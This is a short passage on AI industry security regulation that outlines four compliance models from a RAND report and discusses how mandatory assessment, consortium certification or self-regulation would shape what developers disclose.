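Rules could do the same for the whole industry. A RAND report on compliance outlines four models. In one, the government enforces security standards on high-risk developers. In another, it authorizes developers whose products federal agencies may use. In a third, an industry consortium handles certification. In the last, companies regulate themselves and cooperate more closely with the government on standards, intelligence and technical expertise.

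If assessment were mandatory, outsiders would know that every developer had a score and would have reason to suspect that those who didn't publish theirs had done badly, as Grossman and Milgrom argued about sellers. The consortium could have a similar effect if customers came to expect its certificate, although its members would have an interest in a standard they could all pass. Under self-regulation, developers would still decide what to publish.
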